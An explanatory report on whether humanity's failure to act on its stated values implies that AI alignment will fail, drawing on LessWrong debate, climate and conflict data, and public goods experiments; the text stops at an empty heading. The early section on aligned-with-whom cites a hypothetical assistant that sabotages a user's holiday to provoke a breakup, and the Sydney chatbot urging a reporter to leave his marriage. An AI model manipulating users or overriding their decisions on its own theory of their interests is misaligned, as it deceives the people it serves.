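# Collective human failure as a reference point for AI alignment

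## The argument, its premises and its terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned when its goals and behaviour match what some specified people intend or value. Alignment researchers look for ways to make systems aligned and to check that they are. They worry that a system more capable than its makers, acting for goals that nobody wanted, could do irreversible harm. Most of their work concerns the machine, particularly how it learns and what it ends up pursuing.

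Another argument starts from the premise that people say they want peace, a stable climate and an end to poverty, but humanity as a whole does not reliably act to get them. If humans cannot act together on their own values, nobody should expect a system designed to serve those values to act on them either.

In its plainest form, the argument circulates mostly in essays and comment threads. In *The AI Alignment Problem Is Really a Human Alignment Problem*, Powers (2026) asks whether the greatest obstacle to aligning AI with humanity is that humanity has not yet learned to align with itself. A reference class is the set of past cases from which one judges how likely something is in a new case. Anyone who reasons this way uses a reference class whose only member, humanity, is not a machine.

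The premise that people are unable to align with each other is itself open to doubt. The blogger NonZeroSumJames wrote a series on that inability, then began a second series partly to argue against the first. *AN AMICABLE APE* takes up a suggestion from the technologist Emmett Shear that humans may be uniquely equipped to create alignment.

### Aligned with whom, and with what

In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) describes the common picture of alignment as a map f that is supposed to carry a set of human preferences X into a machine's goal function Y. Vinding complains that researchers work on Y and f while they remain deeply confused about X.

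In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) ask whether alignment, if it is a relation between an AI and some human system, is reflexive, meaning that the human system is also aligned with itself. They think that under most definitions, either it clearly is not or nobody can tell. Their toy model of the human system has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. The parts might be one person's impulses or a country's voters. "What the system wants" could mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce, one that left no way to satisfy any part more without satisfying another less.

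The choice has practical effects. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant to help choose a couple's holiday destination. The assistant works out that the user, after years of reflection, would want to end the relationship, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The assistant serves the parts (or its theory of them) and ignores the decision the person actually made.

This report distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants it to do. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a precursor to this idea, the DWIM ("Do What I Mean") command on an old Lisp computer. A programmer who got an error could type it, and the machine would try to guess the instruction the programmer had meant to give.

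An AI has value alignment if it acts on values that are good or widely shared, whatever a particular user asks. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, define the alignment problem in roughly this way, as ensuring that highly capable systems are "properly aligned with values", and their definition doesn't mention users. If a user asks for something bad, such as a letter that will cheat a pensioner, an intent-aligned system writes it and a value-aligned system refuses.

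An AI can also have more than one principal. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love to a New York Times reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Most people took this for plain misalignment, but the reporter presumably wanted a story that his peers would remember, and he got one. Microsoft seems to have wanted a chatbot that was helpful, engaging and inoffensive, and those aims conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some unstated choice of whose wishes matter, and which of those wishes.

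Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system accomplishes the goals of the entity operating it, from social alignment, which concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society. Peace and a stable climate are social goods, so the argument from human failure bears mainly on social alignment and much less on direct alignment. The fact that nations go to war is little evidence about whether a machine can follow an instruction. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, intent alignment does not require an AI to share human values, and the human record of acting on those values is largely irrelevant to it.

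The word "values" can also mean several things. Stated values are what people say they value, in surveys, laws, treaties or conversation. Revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. Reflective values are what they would endorse if they had good information and thought carefully. For example, a voter might tell a pollster that the climate matters most to her, then vote against a fuel tax. After a month with the evidence, she would support the tax if the money came back as a rebate.

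Beyond Singularity (2025) argues in *The 'Bad Parent' Problem* that what people say differs from what they reward. Society praises honesty and cooperation but frequently admires success gained through deceit or exploitation. Reflective values are harder to identify, because nobody has finished reflecting. The best-known proposal for aiming an AI at them is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit and Hadshar think this is at least the right direction, but far from anything an engineer could write down as a training objective.

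Of the terms defined here, "coordination failure" and "value conflict" matter most for what follows. In a coordination failure, a group ends up with an outcome that its members, by their own values, like less than another they could have reached together. In a value conflict, people want incompatible things, so no outcome satisfies all of them. Two countries that keep arming although both would rather disarm have a coordination failure, while two countries that each want sole possession of the same city have a value conflict. Either can end in war, and an observer who sees only the war cannot tell which led to it. The phrase "humanity is not aligned with itself" covers both, which is a good reason to avoid it.

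### A comment on LessWrong

At the end of 2023, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor published "A case for AI alignment being difficult" on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal debate. Taylor begins by asking what human values are and, to answer this, assumes that the brain contains one or more approximate optimisers. An optimiser here is a process that ranks possible outcomes and selects the actions predicted to lead to the better ones.

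A reader replied with what the reader called a conundrum. The reader signs as mc1soft, and the site keeps the exchange on a page headed *All of mc1soft's Comments + Replies*. The comment is short and loosely put together, but it contains every step that the longer essays rely on. Set out in order, it goes:

1. If someone asks them, people say that they value a peaceful, stable society. (Empirical.)
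2. The human mind contains one or more optimisers. (An assumption, taken over from Taylor.)
3. These optimisers work for the individual, the family or the local group, while the stated value concerns society at large. (Empirical. The comment calls it likely and cites no study.)
4. When many agents optimise at that smaller scope, cooperation on shared goods is unstable. (Partly mathematics, partly empirical.)
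5. Nothing about humans is special. What matters is the values and the scope of optimisation, whatever sort of being has them. (An assumption, and the comment labels it as one.)

Therefore any entities, AI systems and extraterrestrials included, that have the same values and the same scope of optimisation will produce similar results.

mc1soft bases the fourth premise on two standard results and on Peter Turchin's historical work on recurrent cycles of elite competition and violence. The first result is the last-turn problem. Suppose two self-interested players know that they will meet exactly ten times, and that each gains a little in any round by cheating. In round ten neither has any future goodwill to protect, so both cheat. Nothing in round nine can change that, so both cheat in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The second result is that cooperation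 is unstable on public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed.

The mathematics is sound if its conditions hold, but whether human societies meet them is an empirical question. Few real relationships have a last round that everyone can foresee. mc1soft suggests elsewhere that people treat an exceptionally valuable turn as though it were the last, and gives the example of the American tobacco lawsuits, in which lawyers on the same side ended up suing each other. mc1soft says this anecdote comes from life, not from systematic research.

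The argument depends more on the fifth premise, which has less support. mc1soft reasons that the equations of game theory contain no term for a species or its evolutionary past, so the past must not matter. As further evidence, mc1soft points to ants, which presumably optimise for something much larger than a single ant and still fight large wars. Another commenter, "the gears to ascension", objected with some hesitation that evolutionary game theory seems to contradict this. That field studies how strategies spread through a population as the successful ones leave more copies, and the outcome can depend heavily on which strategies were present at the start. Even if the payoff table leaves out history, the choice of which table and players to put into the model depends on it.

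Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, traces people's tribalism, loyalty to strong leaders and nastiness to other tribes to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps, according to Fortune (2026). Hinton uses this account to explain the danger from AI, but it also puts a condition on premise 5. If those traits came from a particular kind of competition, one should expect them in beings that have gone through something similar. Whether an AI has done so depends on how people build it.

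The argument also has a gap. Its conclusion covers only entities with both the same values and the same scope, so it applies to an aligned AI only if an AI aligned with humans would take on their narrow scope along with their values. The comment doesn't state this sixth premise, and it doesn't follow from the first five. mc1soft later proposes that two groups can cooperate for the long term only if each wants the other to continue, enough to limit its own expansion. This suggests that scope could make a difference, since beings who wanted that would have a wider scope than premise 3 describes, and on mc1soft's account they might keep the peace.

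### Taylor's reply

Taylor's answer to the comment was brief. The relevant values, Taylor wrote, are those of the optimisers and not what people say.

This bears on premise 1. Taylor does not dispute that people say they value a peaceful society, but questions whether this shows what they value. Elsewhere in the discussion, Taylor argues that people falsify their preferences, and that what they pursue is harder to fake than what they say. The comment relies on a mismatch between people's values and their actions. If values are defined by what people pursue, that mismatch disappears, because people were acting on the values they had, which were mostly about themselves and the people near them.

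The reply does not refute premises 3, 4 and 5, which together still predict trouble. A man who cares only about his family has every reason to prefer peace to war, since war may kill them. If he and a million others like him end up in a war anyway, they have failed to coordinate by their own narrow values, whether or not they ever stated an ideal. Taylor's definition does remove the charge of hypocrisy, and with it the idea that humanity has one agreed goal and does not care enough to pursue it.

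It also makes the question of who the AI's principal is more pressing. Taylor points out that many human values refer back to the person who has them. Alice, for example, wants good food in her own stomach. An AI that copied this desire would want food in its own stomach, so an AI that serves her must first translate the desire into one about Alice. It then serves Alice and not society. In the reply to the comment, Taylor accepts that an AI aligned with somebody else might serve one badly, mostly because people are partly selfish and to a lesser extent because their principles differ. Taylor suggests that better incentives or social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision) might help, and adds that different people's values overlap significantly.

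The line between professed and pursued values is less clear than Taylor's reply suggests, because a value that a child learns to profess can become one that the adult pursues. Someone who cares about reflective values will also reject both sides' starting points. If most people would endorse a peaceful society after careful thought, then premise 1 is partly right, even though poll answers are poor evidence for it. The first premise therefore depends on whether "values" means stated, pursued or reflective values, and a writer who switches between these meanings can make the human record look as bad or as good as they like.

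### Four conclusions from one premise

Writers who agree that humanity fails to act on its values draw at least four different conclusions about AI, but often treat them as one. Each conclusion needs its own argument, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another or even count against it.

The most direct conclusion is that alignment is unlikely to succeed. This forecast assumes that whatever stops humans from acting on human values must also be present in a machine that people design to act on them. mc1soft comes close to this conclusion in a second comment, which argues that any alignment other than a faithful extension of human conduct must count as speculative, since nobody has a realistic copy of society on which to test it. But a lack of tests is a reason for uncertainty, and concluding that success is unlikely requires a further argument.

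A second group concludes that there is no target to align to. This is Vinding's worry about X, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller puts it as a question in the title *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* The conclusion requires deep disagreement and some reason why no fair procedure could produce a goal despite it. Failure to act is irrelevant, because people can cooperate well while disagreeing about everything, or agree on everything and never get organised. The more of human history one attributes to coordination failure, the weaker the case that there is nothing to aim for, because a coordination failure by definition requires an outcome that all the members prefer to the one they got, and an AI could aim at that outcome.

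AI may still be made safe without an agreed set of values to align it with. In a LessWrong exchange titled *I consider alignment impossible(yes, literally and completely)*, one participant accepts that constant disagreement about basic values rules out safety through alignment, but not safety by other means. People might instead control a system whatever its goals, or build tools that respond to specific requests and have no goals.

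The third conclusion is that an aligned AI would copy human failures. mc1soft says explicitly that if people truly carried out alignment with human values, they should expect "an extension of human rights and wrongs", perhaps at a faster pace. Beyond Singularity argues similarly that an AI will learn from records of what people do as well as from instructions about what they approve of. The extra inference here concerns how the failings get from people into the AI. They might come through the training data, or through the narrow scope of the unstated sixth premise. This conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the first, that alignment will probably fail. In the third, the trouble arises because alignment succeeds, but with the wrong target. A writer can hold both conclusions only by using "alignment" in two senses.

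Finally, some writers conclude that the people building AI will fail to develop it safely. Powers describes companies that all understand the risk but cannot be certain that their competitors will hold back, so each may rationally speed up even though all would do better to cooperate. Rowson (2026) argues in *AGI* that safety depends on teaching AI to choose the right goals, and that humans have chosen the wrong goal for AI by trying to build artificial general intelligence at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a "paradox of trust", in which people who cannot trust their human rivals expect to trust the machines they are racing to build. These arguments assume that safe development takes more time, money or restraint than competitors will give it, but they don't imply that alignment is technically hard or that human values are incoherent. The assumption concerns a few companies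 and governments, so it could be false even if every pessimistic claim about the rest of humanity were true.

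## How far humanity acts on the values it states

Writers who argue from human failure usually treat it as too obvious to check that humanity does not act on its stated values. Climate is the best test case because good records exist of both what people say and what ends up in the atmosphere.

### What people say about the climate, and what they emit

The Global Climate Change Survey is the fullest record of what people say they would do about global warming. It added four questions to the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, and interviewers put them to nearly 130,000 people aged 15 or over in 125 countries, which produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The main question was whether the respondent would contribute 1% of household income every month to fight global warming. The survey used 1% because it falls within the range of earlier estimates of what cutting emissions would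 cost, so people who said yes were agreeing to pay roughly the real cost.

Worldwide, 69% were willing to give the full 1%, and another 6% would have given a smaller amount. In 114 of the 125 countries, a majority was willing to give the full 1%. When asked about their national government, 89% said it should do more. Our World in Data, a research site, notes that other studies also find that majorities regard climate change as a problem.

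Interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would give the 1%. The average guess was 43, which is 26 points too low, and people guessed too low in every country. For each extra point in a person's guess, their own probability of being willing to give was about half a percentage point higher. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people assume that others resemble them. But if low expectations do make people less willing to give, part of the shortfall comes from misjudging others rather than from indifference.

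The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Much of the fall is in oil, probably because of the energy shock from the war in Iran. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives a range for fossil emissions from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so even the fossil decrease is uncertain.

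Data from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, show that dips in fossil emissions since 1960 coincided with two oil crises, the end of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought the largest drop, 5.7%. Nobody brought about any of these events to protect the climate, and emissions went back up after each one.

Every year the UN Environment Programme reports how far emissions are from meeting the goal governments set in Paris in 2015, which was to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary of the latest edition. Total greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by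 7.2 billion, four times as much.

The world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to return to that level by 2100 with the smallest overshoot still possible. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), their current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% if fully kept. Keeping those pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, compared with 2.8°C under present policies. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) describes a "chasm between rhetoric and action". Most of the shortfall is between the limit governments agreed to and what they have pledged, and a smaller part is between their pledges and the policies they have enacted.

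All of this supports the pessimists, but the trend in emissions is more encouraging than their level. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) cites a finding by the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, that carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 18.4% in the decade before the Paris Agreement and by 1.2% in the decade after it. Before Paris, the world was heading for 4°C of warming. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide.

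A change of a tenth of a degree in either direction should not be given much weight. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) reports that a year ago the same UN exercise put warming under full pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. Part of that improvement on the previous estimate came from a change of method. This year's figure is worse, partly because the United States has left the agreement and partly because, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), scientists have revised their estimates of past emissions.

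It is harder to say how much of the slowdown comes from people acting on their values. Solar power is now cheap enough that a farmer may buy panels just to save money on running a pump. But it became cheap partly because some governments paid above the market price for it when it was expensive. Germany began doing so on a large scale in 2000, and concern for the environment was a main reason. So some of today's self-interested purchases depend on earlier ones made partly for the environment.

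### Poverty, peace and the 2030 deadline

Climate might be an unusually bad case, so the Sustainable Development Goals are a broader test. Every member of the United Nations adopted them in 2015, and they are the most comprehensive list of values that governments have jointly endorsed. The 17 goals are divided into 169 targets, most due by 2030.

In its 2025 progress report, the UN found that 18% of the targets it could assess were on track and 17% were making moderate progress. Progress was marginal on 31%, and there was none on 17%. The remaining 18% had fallen below their 2015 level.

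These shares look bad partly because governments set ambitious targets. Many of the targets are to end something entirely, such as hunger or extreme poverty, within 15 years, so a country that only halves its hunger misses the target. The earlier goals were more modest. One was to halve the 1990 rate of extreme poverty by 2015, and the world did so about five years early. By the World Bank's measures, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from more than two billion in 1990 to roughly 800 million in 2025, even though the world's population grew by almost three billion.

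That success is hard to interpret too. China accounts for a large part of it, and the Chinese government was pursuing economic growth for its own reasons long before the UN set a target. Humanity can reach a stated goal for other reasons, so success does not prove that anyone acted on the value behind it. People may also try to meet a very ambitious target and still miss it.

Humanity has done worse at keeping the peace. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that counts wars, recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. Nearly all of these governments belong to the United Nations and have therefore promised to settle their disputes peacefully. The count does not distinguish coordination failures from value conflicts, but it does show that making this promise is a poor predictor of whether a government will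 keep it.

### Turchin's cycles

mc1soft's comment on LessWrong relies on a much longer record, a database of over a hundred historical cycles built on Peter Turchin's theory, and takes two figures from it. Destructive phases turn violent, or at least do great damage, about 90% of the time, and elites cooperate to end the trouble less than 10% of the time. If this were right, it would be the nearest thing anyone has to a measured failure rate for human cooperation. The commenter gives no reference for either figure.

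Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, argues that a "wealth pump" moves income from ordinary workers to the rich, the number of people who expect elite positions grows faster than the number of positions, and those who miss out start to fight the established order. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), he and the historian Sergey Nefedov described eight such cycles in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome, each lasting a century or more. Within the unstable phases they also saw a shorter cycle, in which a generation that has lived through violence keeps the peace and a later generation without that experience breaks it. The commenter who said that "every other cycle" turns violent may have been misremembering this shorter cycle.

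Turchin's *End Times* (2023) has the closest match for the commenter's percentages. It draws on about a hundred past crises, three-quarters of which ended in revolution, civil war or both. Turchin also discusses exceptions. The ruling classes in Britain during Chartism, the mass movement for the vote, and in Russia after the Crimean War made enough concessions to avoid a revolution, though in Russia this only delayed it by about half a century. The commenter is therefore right about the general pattern but probably too pessimistic about the percentages. A crisis can also end without a civil war even if elites didn't cooperate to solve it, so the share solved by cooperation can't be calculated by subtracting the share that ended in civil war from 100%.

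Later work by the same group casts doubt on any fixed percentage. In the 2024 paper *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way*, Daniel Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues expanded the database to 168 crises and found no typical one. Outcomes varied widely, and a society's size, its religion and how recently it existed did little to predict them.

Many historians doubt that thin and uneven records of ancient unrest can support this kind of counting, and an error in a related study gave them good reason. In 2019 a team that included Turchin published a paper in *Nature* on whether belief in moralising gods came before or after large societies, using Seshat, a historical database from the same research programme. Other researchers showed that the team had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that people did not hold them, and that the result depended on this choice. The team retracted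 the paper in 2021. That error does not affect the crisis data, but those data also depend on many judgements about how to interpret gaps in the sources.

A database of crises is also likely to undercount the kind of cooperation at issue, because where elites compromised early, there may have been no crisis for a later historian to record. Hardly any of these elites professed the values in question, either. A Roman senator, for example, did not claim to want a more equal society and then fail to act on it. At most, Turchin's cycles are evidence about how often ruling groups restrain themselves. That bears on whether people look after narrow interests, but it is weak evidence of whether they act on the values they state.

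### Ozone and smallpox

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect at the start of 1989. Under the original text, rich countries only had to halve their use of CFCs. Governments then tightened it repeatedly, and in 1990 they agreed on a full phase-out and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

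The Montreal Protocol is among the most successful international agreements. Countries have phased out roughly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has also remained effective despite violations. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

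Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1966 the World Health Organization's members approved the budget for an intensified campaign against it by only two votes. When the campaign began the next year, the disease was still infecting 10 to 15 million people annually. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid most of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign throughout, despite the Cold War.

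Both problems had features that climate change lacks. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they found substitutes, so few people had to change how they lived. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate, stressed that American officials expected the United States to gain far more than it spent, even if it acted alone. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. By contrast, fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, and most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to people elsewhere.

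The biology of smallpox made it much easier to eradicate. The virus lives only in humans, nearly everyone who catches it develops a visible rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protects for years. Teams could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, without reaching the whole population. The World Health Organization also tried to eradicate malaria, starting in 1955, but gave up on the global goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticide and money had run short. Human nature can hardly explain why the same organisation, with many of the same member governments, failed at malaria while it was succeeding at smallpox.

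The smallpox campaign and the phase-out of CFCs were both somewhat messier than their reputations suggest. Vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force in the last stages of the smallpox campaign. Both problems also look easier now that they have been solved. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, spent years arguing against regulation, and a delegate voting on smallpox eradication in 1966 had just watched the malaria campaign falter and had good reason to vote against another one.

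### What the comparisons leave out

People can say yes in a survey without giving up any money, so the climate researchers tested their question on about 2,000 Americans who also had real money to divide between themselves and a climate charity. Those who had said yes to the 1% gave 43% more than those who had said no. The answers therefore carry some information about what people will do, which is a reason not to ignore them altogether. But a single donation in an experiment is a much smaller commitment than giving up 1% of one's income every month. People who agree to an interview may also be more obliging than those who don't, and in the median country where Gallup polled by telephone, the response rate was 9%.

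Referendums are a harder test because a yes vote has consequences. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and put a levy on air tickets. Two years later 59% of those voting approved another law, which committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies. The Swiss probably didn't care much more about the climate by then, but the cost of the second law was harder to see.

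Most surveys also ask about one value at a time, although the same money and political effort have to serve all of them. Before the UN adopted the current goals, it invited people to choose six priorities from a list of 16, and nearly ten million did. They chose a good education most often and action on climate change least often. The participants were self-selected, so they weren't a representative sample, but the result is compatible with 89% wanting more climate action, because a person can sincerely want that and still put schools, doctors and jobs ahead of it.

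Some events in the record are among both its worst failures and its best successes. Nearly 800 million people in China left extreme poverty over four decades, in an economy that ran mainly on coal. On a smaller scale, the Indian government fixes petrol and diesel prices, and CSIRO notes that this is why the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did not reduce India's road transport emissions. An official who keeps fuel affordable for poor households is acting on a value that most people share, though climate scientists are measuring a different one.

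The people most willing to pay tend to live where there are the fewest emissions to cut. In the poorest fifth of countries in the climate survey, an average of 78% of respondents would give 1% of their income, compared with 62% in the richest fifth. The members of the G20 group of large economies, excluding the African Union, produce 76% of the world's emissions. When 89% of respondents want their governments to do more and the governments do too little, the fault may lie in how countries turn opinion into policy. That would be a failure, but "humanity does not act on its values" describes it badly, since most of these people never had the power to decide.

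Finally, these cases are not a random sample. Writers mention war, climate and poverty because they are unsolved. A letter posted in Lima reaches Osaka because governments set up a common postal system in 1874 and have mostly kept to it since, but essays on human failure don't mention it. The successes are selected too. Defenders of humanity nearly always cite protecting the ozone layer and eradicating smallpox, and they would presumably cite others if there were dozens of equally good examples. Without a full list of what people have jointly wanted, no one can say what fraction of it they achieved.

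### How strong a premise the record supports

Some versions of the premise are false. Humanity has sustained worldwide action on shared goals for decades, across hostile blocs and at some cost. The record also doesn't support a figure such as 90%.

A weaker version of the claim is well supported. When a widely shared goal requires many people to make visible sacrifices now for benefits that come later or go mostly to others, the world usually acts, but much less than it promised and later than it said it would. Climate fits this pattern closely, as do many of the targets for 2030. *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UN's emissions report, describing the climate record as decades of "postponing cuts", which does not necessarily mean that people stopped wanting them.

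It is therefore fair to say that humanity does "not reliably" act on its stated values, if this means that wide agreement on a goal poorly predicts whether the world will reach it. Price, the number of parties that must act and the distribution of the benefits are much better predictors. These are mostly features of the problem and the institutions around it, and a machine need not share them.

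## Why groups fail when their members share a goal

A group can fail even if all its members want the same outcome and know how to reach it, because of how the costs and benefits are divided among them. Economists study this with an experiment called the public goods game.

### The public goods game

Four people sit at separate computers. Each has 20 tokens, which the experimenters will later exchange for money, and decides privately how many to keep and how many to contribute to a common project. For every token that anyone contributes, the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who contributed nothing. If a player contributes g tokens and the group as a whole contributes G, that player ends up with

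20 − g + 0.4 × G

If all four contribute everything, the project receives 80 tokens and each player ends up with 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. All four would rather have 32, so they share a goal. But if three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth keeps 20 tokens and receives 24 from the project, for a total of 44. The three contributors get 24 each.

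A player who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. A contributed token costs its owner one token and returns 0.4, so the owner always loses 0.6. The group gains, because the same token pays out 1.6 in total. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the general condition for this kind of social dilemma, where n is the number of players and a is what each of them receives per token contributed:

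a < 1 < n × a

Contributors always get back less than they put in, because a is below 1, but the group always gains, because n × a is above 1. Outside this range there is no dilemma. If a were 1.2, selfish players would contribute without persuasion, and if n × a were 0.8, the group would lose tokens on every contribution, so nobody should contribute.

The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem with two players. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both inform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives air pollution as an example with many players. Someone who pays to pollute less barely changes the air they breathe, and someone who doesn't pay still gets cleaner air if everyone else does. This is why governments regulate pollution.

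### The assurance problem

Now suppose the project pays nothing unless all four players contribute everything. A bridge is like this, since half a bridge carries no traffic. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 tokens as before, but if anyone keeps any tokens, the others lose what they put in. This is called an assurance problem. The table shows how many tokens one player ends up with in this game and in the original when the other three all contribute everything or all keep everything.

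| | Assurance problem, others contribute | Assurance problem, others keep | Social dilemma, others contribute | Social dilemma, others keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes 20 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Player keeps 20 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 20 |

In the assurance problem, a player should contribute if they expect the others to contribute, and hold back if they expect the others to hold back. Either outcome can last because nobody gains by changing alone. A group can therefore stay at 20 tokens each even though no member would gain by exploiting the rest.

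The group can avoid this failure if its members trust each other enough to contribute. A self-interested player who thinks there is a probability p that all the others will contribute can expect 32 × p tokens from contributing and 20 from keeping, so contributing is better if p is above 62.5%. If the three others decide independently, each has to be about 85% likely to contribute. With 99 others, that rises to about 99.5%, so a large group needs either a great deal of trust or a way to do without it. One way is to make each member's commitment conditional on enough others committing. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after countries that together used most of the world's CFCs had ratified it.

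In the social dilemma, the same trust doesn't give players a financial reason to contribute. A player who is certain that the others will contribute gets 32 tokens by contributing and 44 by keeping their own, while one who is certain that the others will keep theirs gets 8 by contributing and 20 by keeping. Keeping earns 12 more tokens in either case. A solution has to change what the players earn or rely on players who care about something besides their own earnings.

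### What people do with the tokens

Fehr and Gächter, economists at the University of Zurich, ran the game with 112 students in 1996, and the *American Economic Review* published the results in 2000. Every student played ten rounds of the game described above and ten rounds of a version with an extra stage, in which players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Giving someone one point cost one token, and giving the maximum of ten cost 30.

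In some sessions the computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so players were nearly always among strangers. In others, the same four partners stayed together. If everyone were selfish and expected everyone else to be, the extra stage would make no difference. Punishing costs money and, among strangers, earns the punisher nothing, so nobody would punish or fear punishment, and everyone would keep their tokens.

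The students behaved very differently. These were their average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, 75% of strangers and 53% of partners contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed everything. Players punished those who gave less than the rest of the group, and they punished those who gave the least most heavily. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

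In one group of partners, all four members contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and everything ten rounds later, in the last round with punishment. The session lasted about two hours, so their values probably had not changed much in between.

Selfishness is also only part of the reason contributions decline without punishment. Fehr and Gächter report that in a dozen earlier experiments, players began by contributing 40 to 60% of their tokens, and most dropped to nothing only later. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each is down to 1.3 by round ten, although no member set out to give nothing.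 People who match others in this way will also give less if, like respondents in the climate survey, they underestimate how willing others are to contribute.

Punishment also does harm. Fehr and Gächter mention the fuel queues of 1979 in the United States, where drivers fought people who pushed in and one driver was shot dead. In the laboratory, punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer.

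*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It varied 14 features of the game, including the size of the group, the number of rounds and whether players could talk, and tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people. In the first, broader set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the players' tokens. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a second set of experiments, in new settings, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance.

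Results varied widely around these averages. In the first set, punishment cut earnings by 44% in some kinds of game and raised them by 43% in others. The best predictor of its effect was whether the players could talk, but the length of the game and whether the tokens started out in the common fund also mattered. Even without punishment, Alsobay and colleagues' players contributed far more than the students in 1996. The experiments therefore don't measure a fixed human tendency to cooperate or to free-ride.

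### Reaching a target

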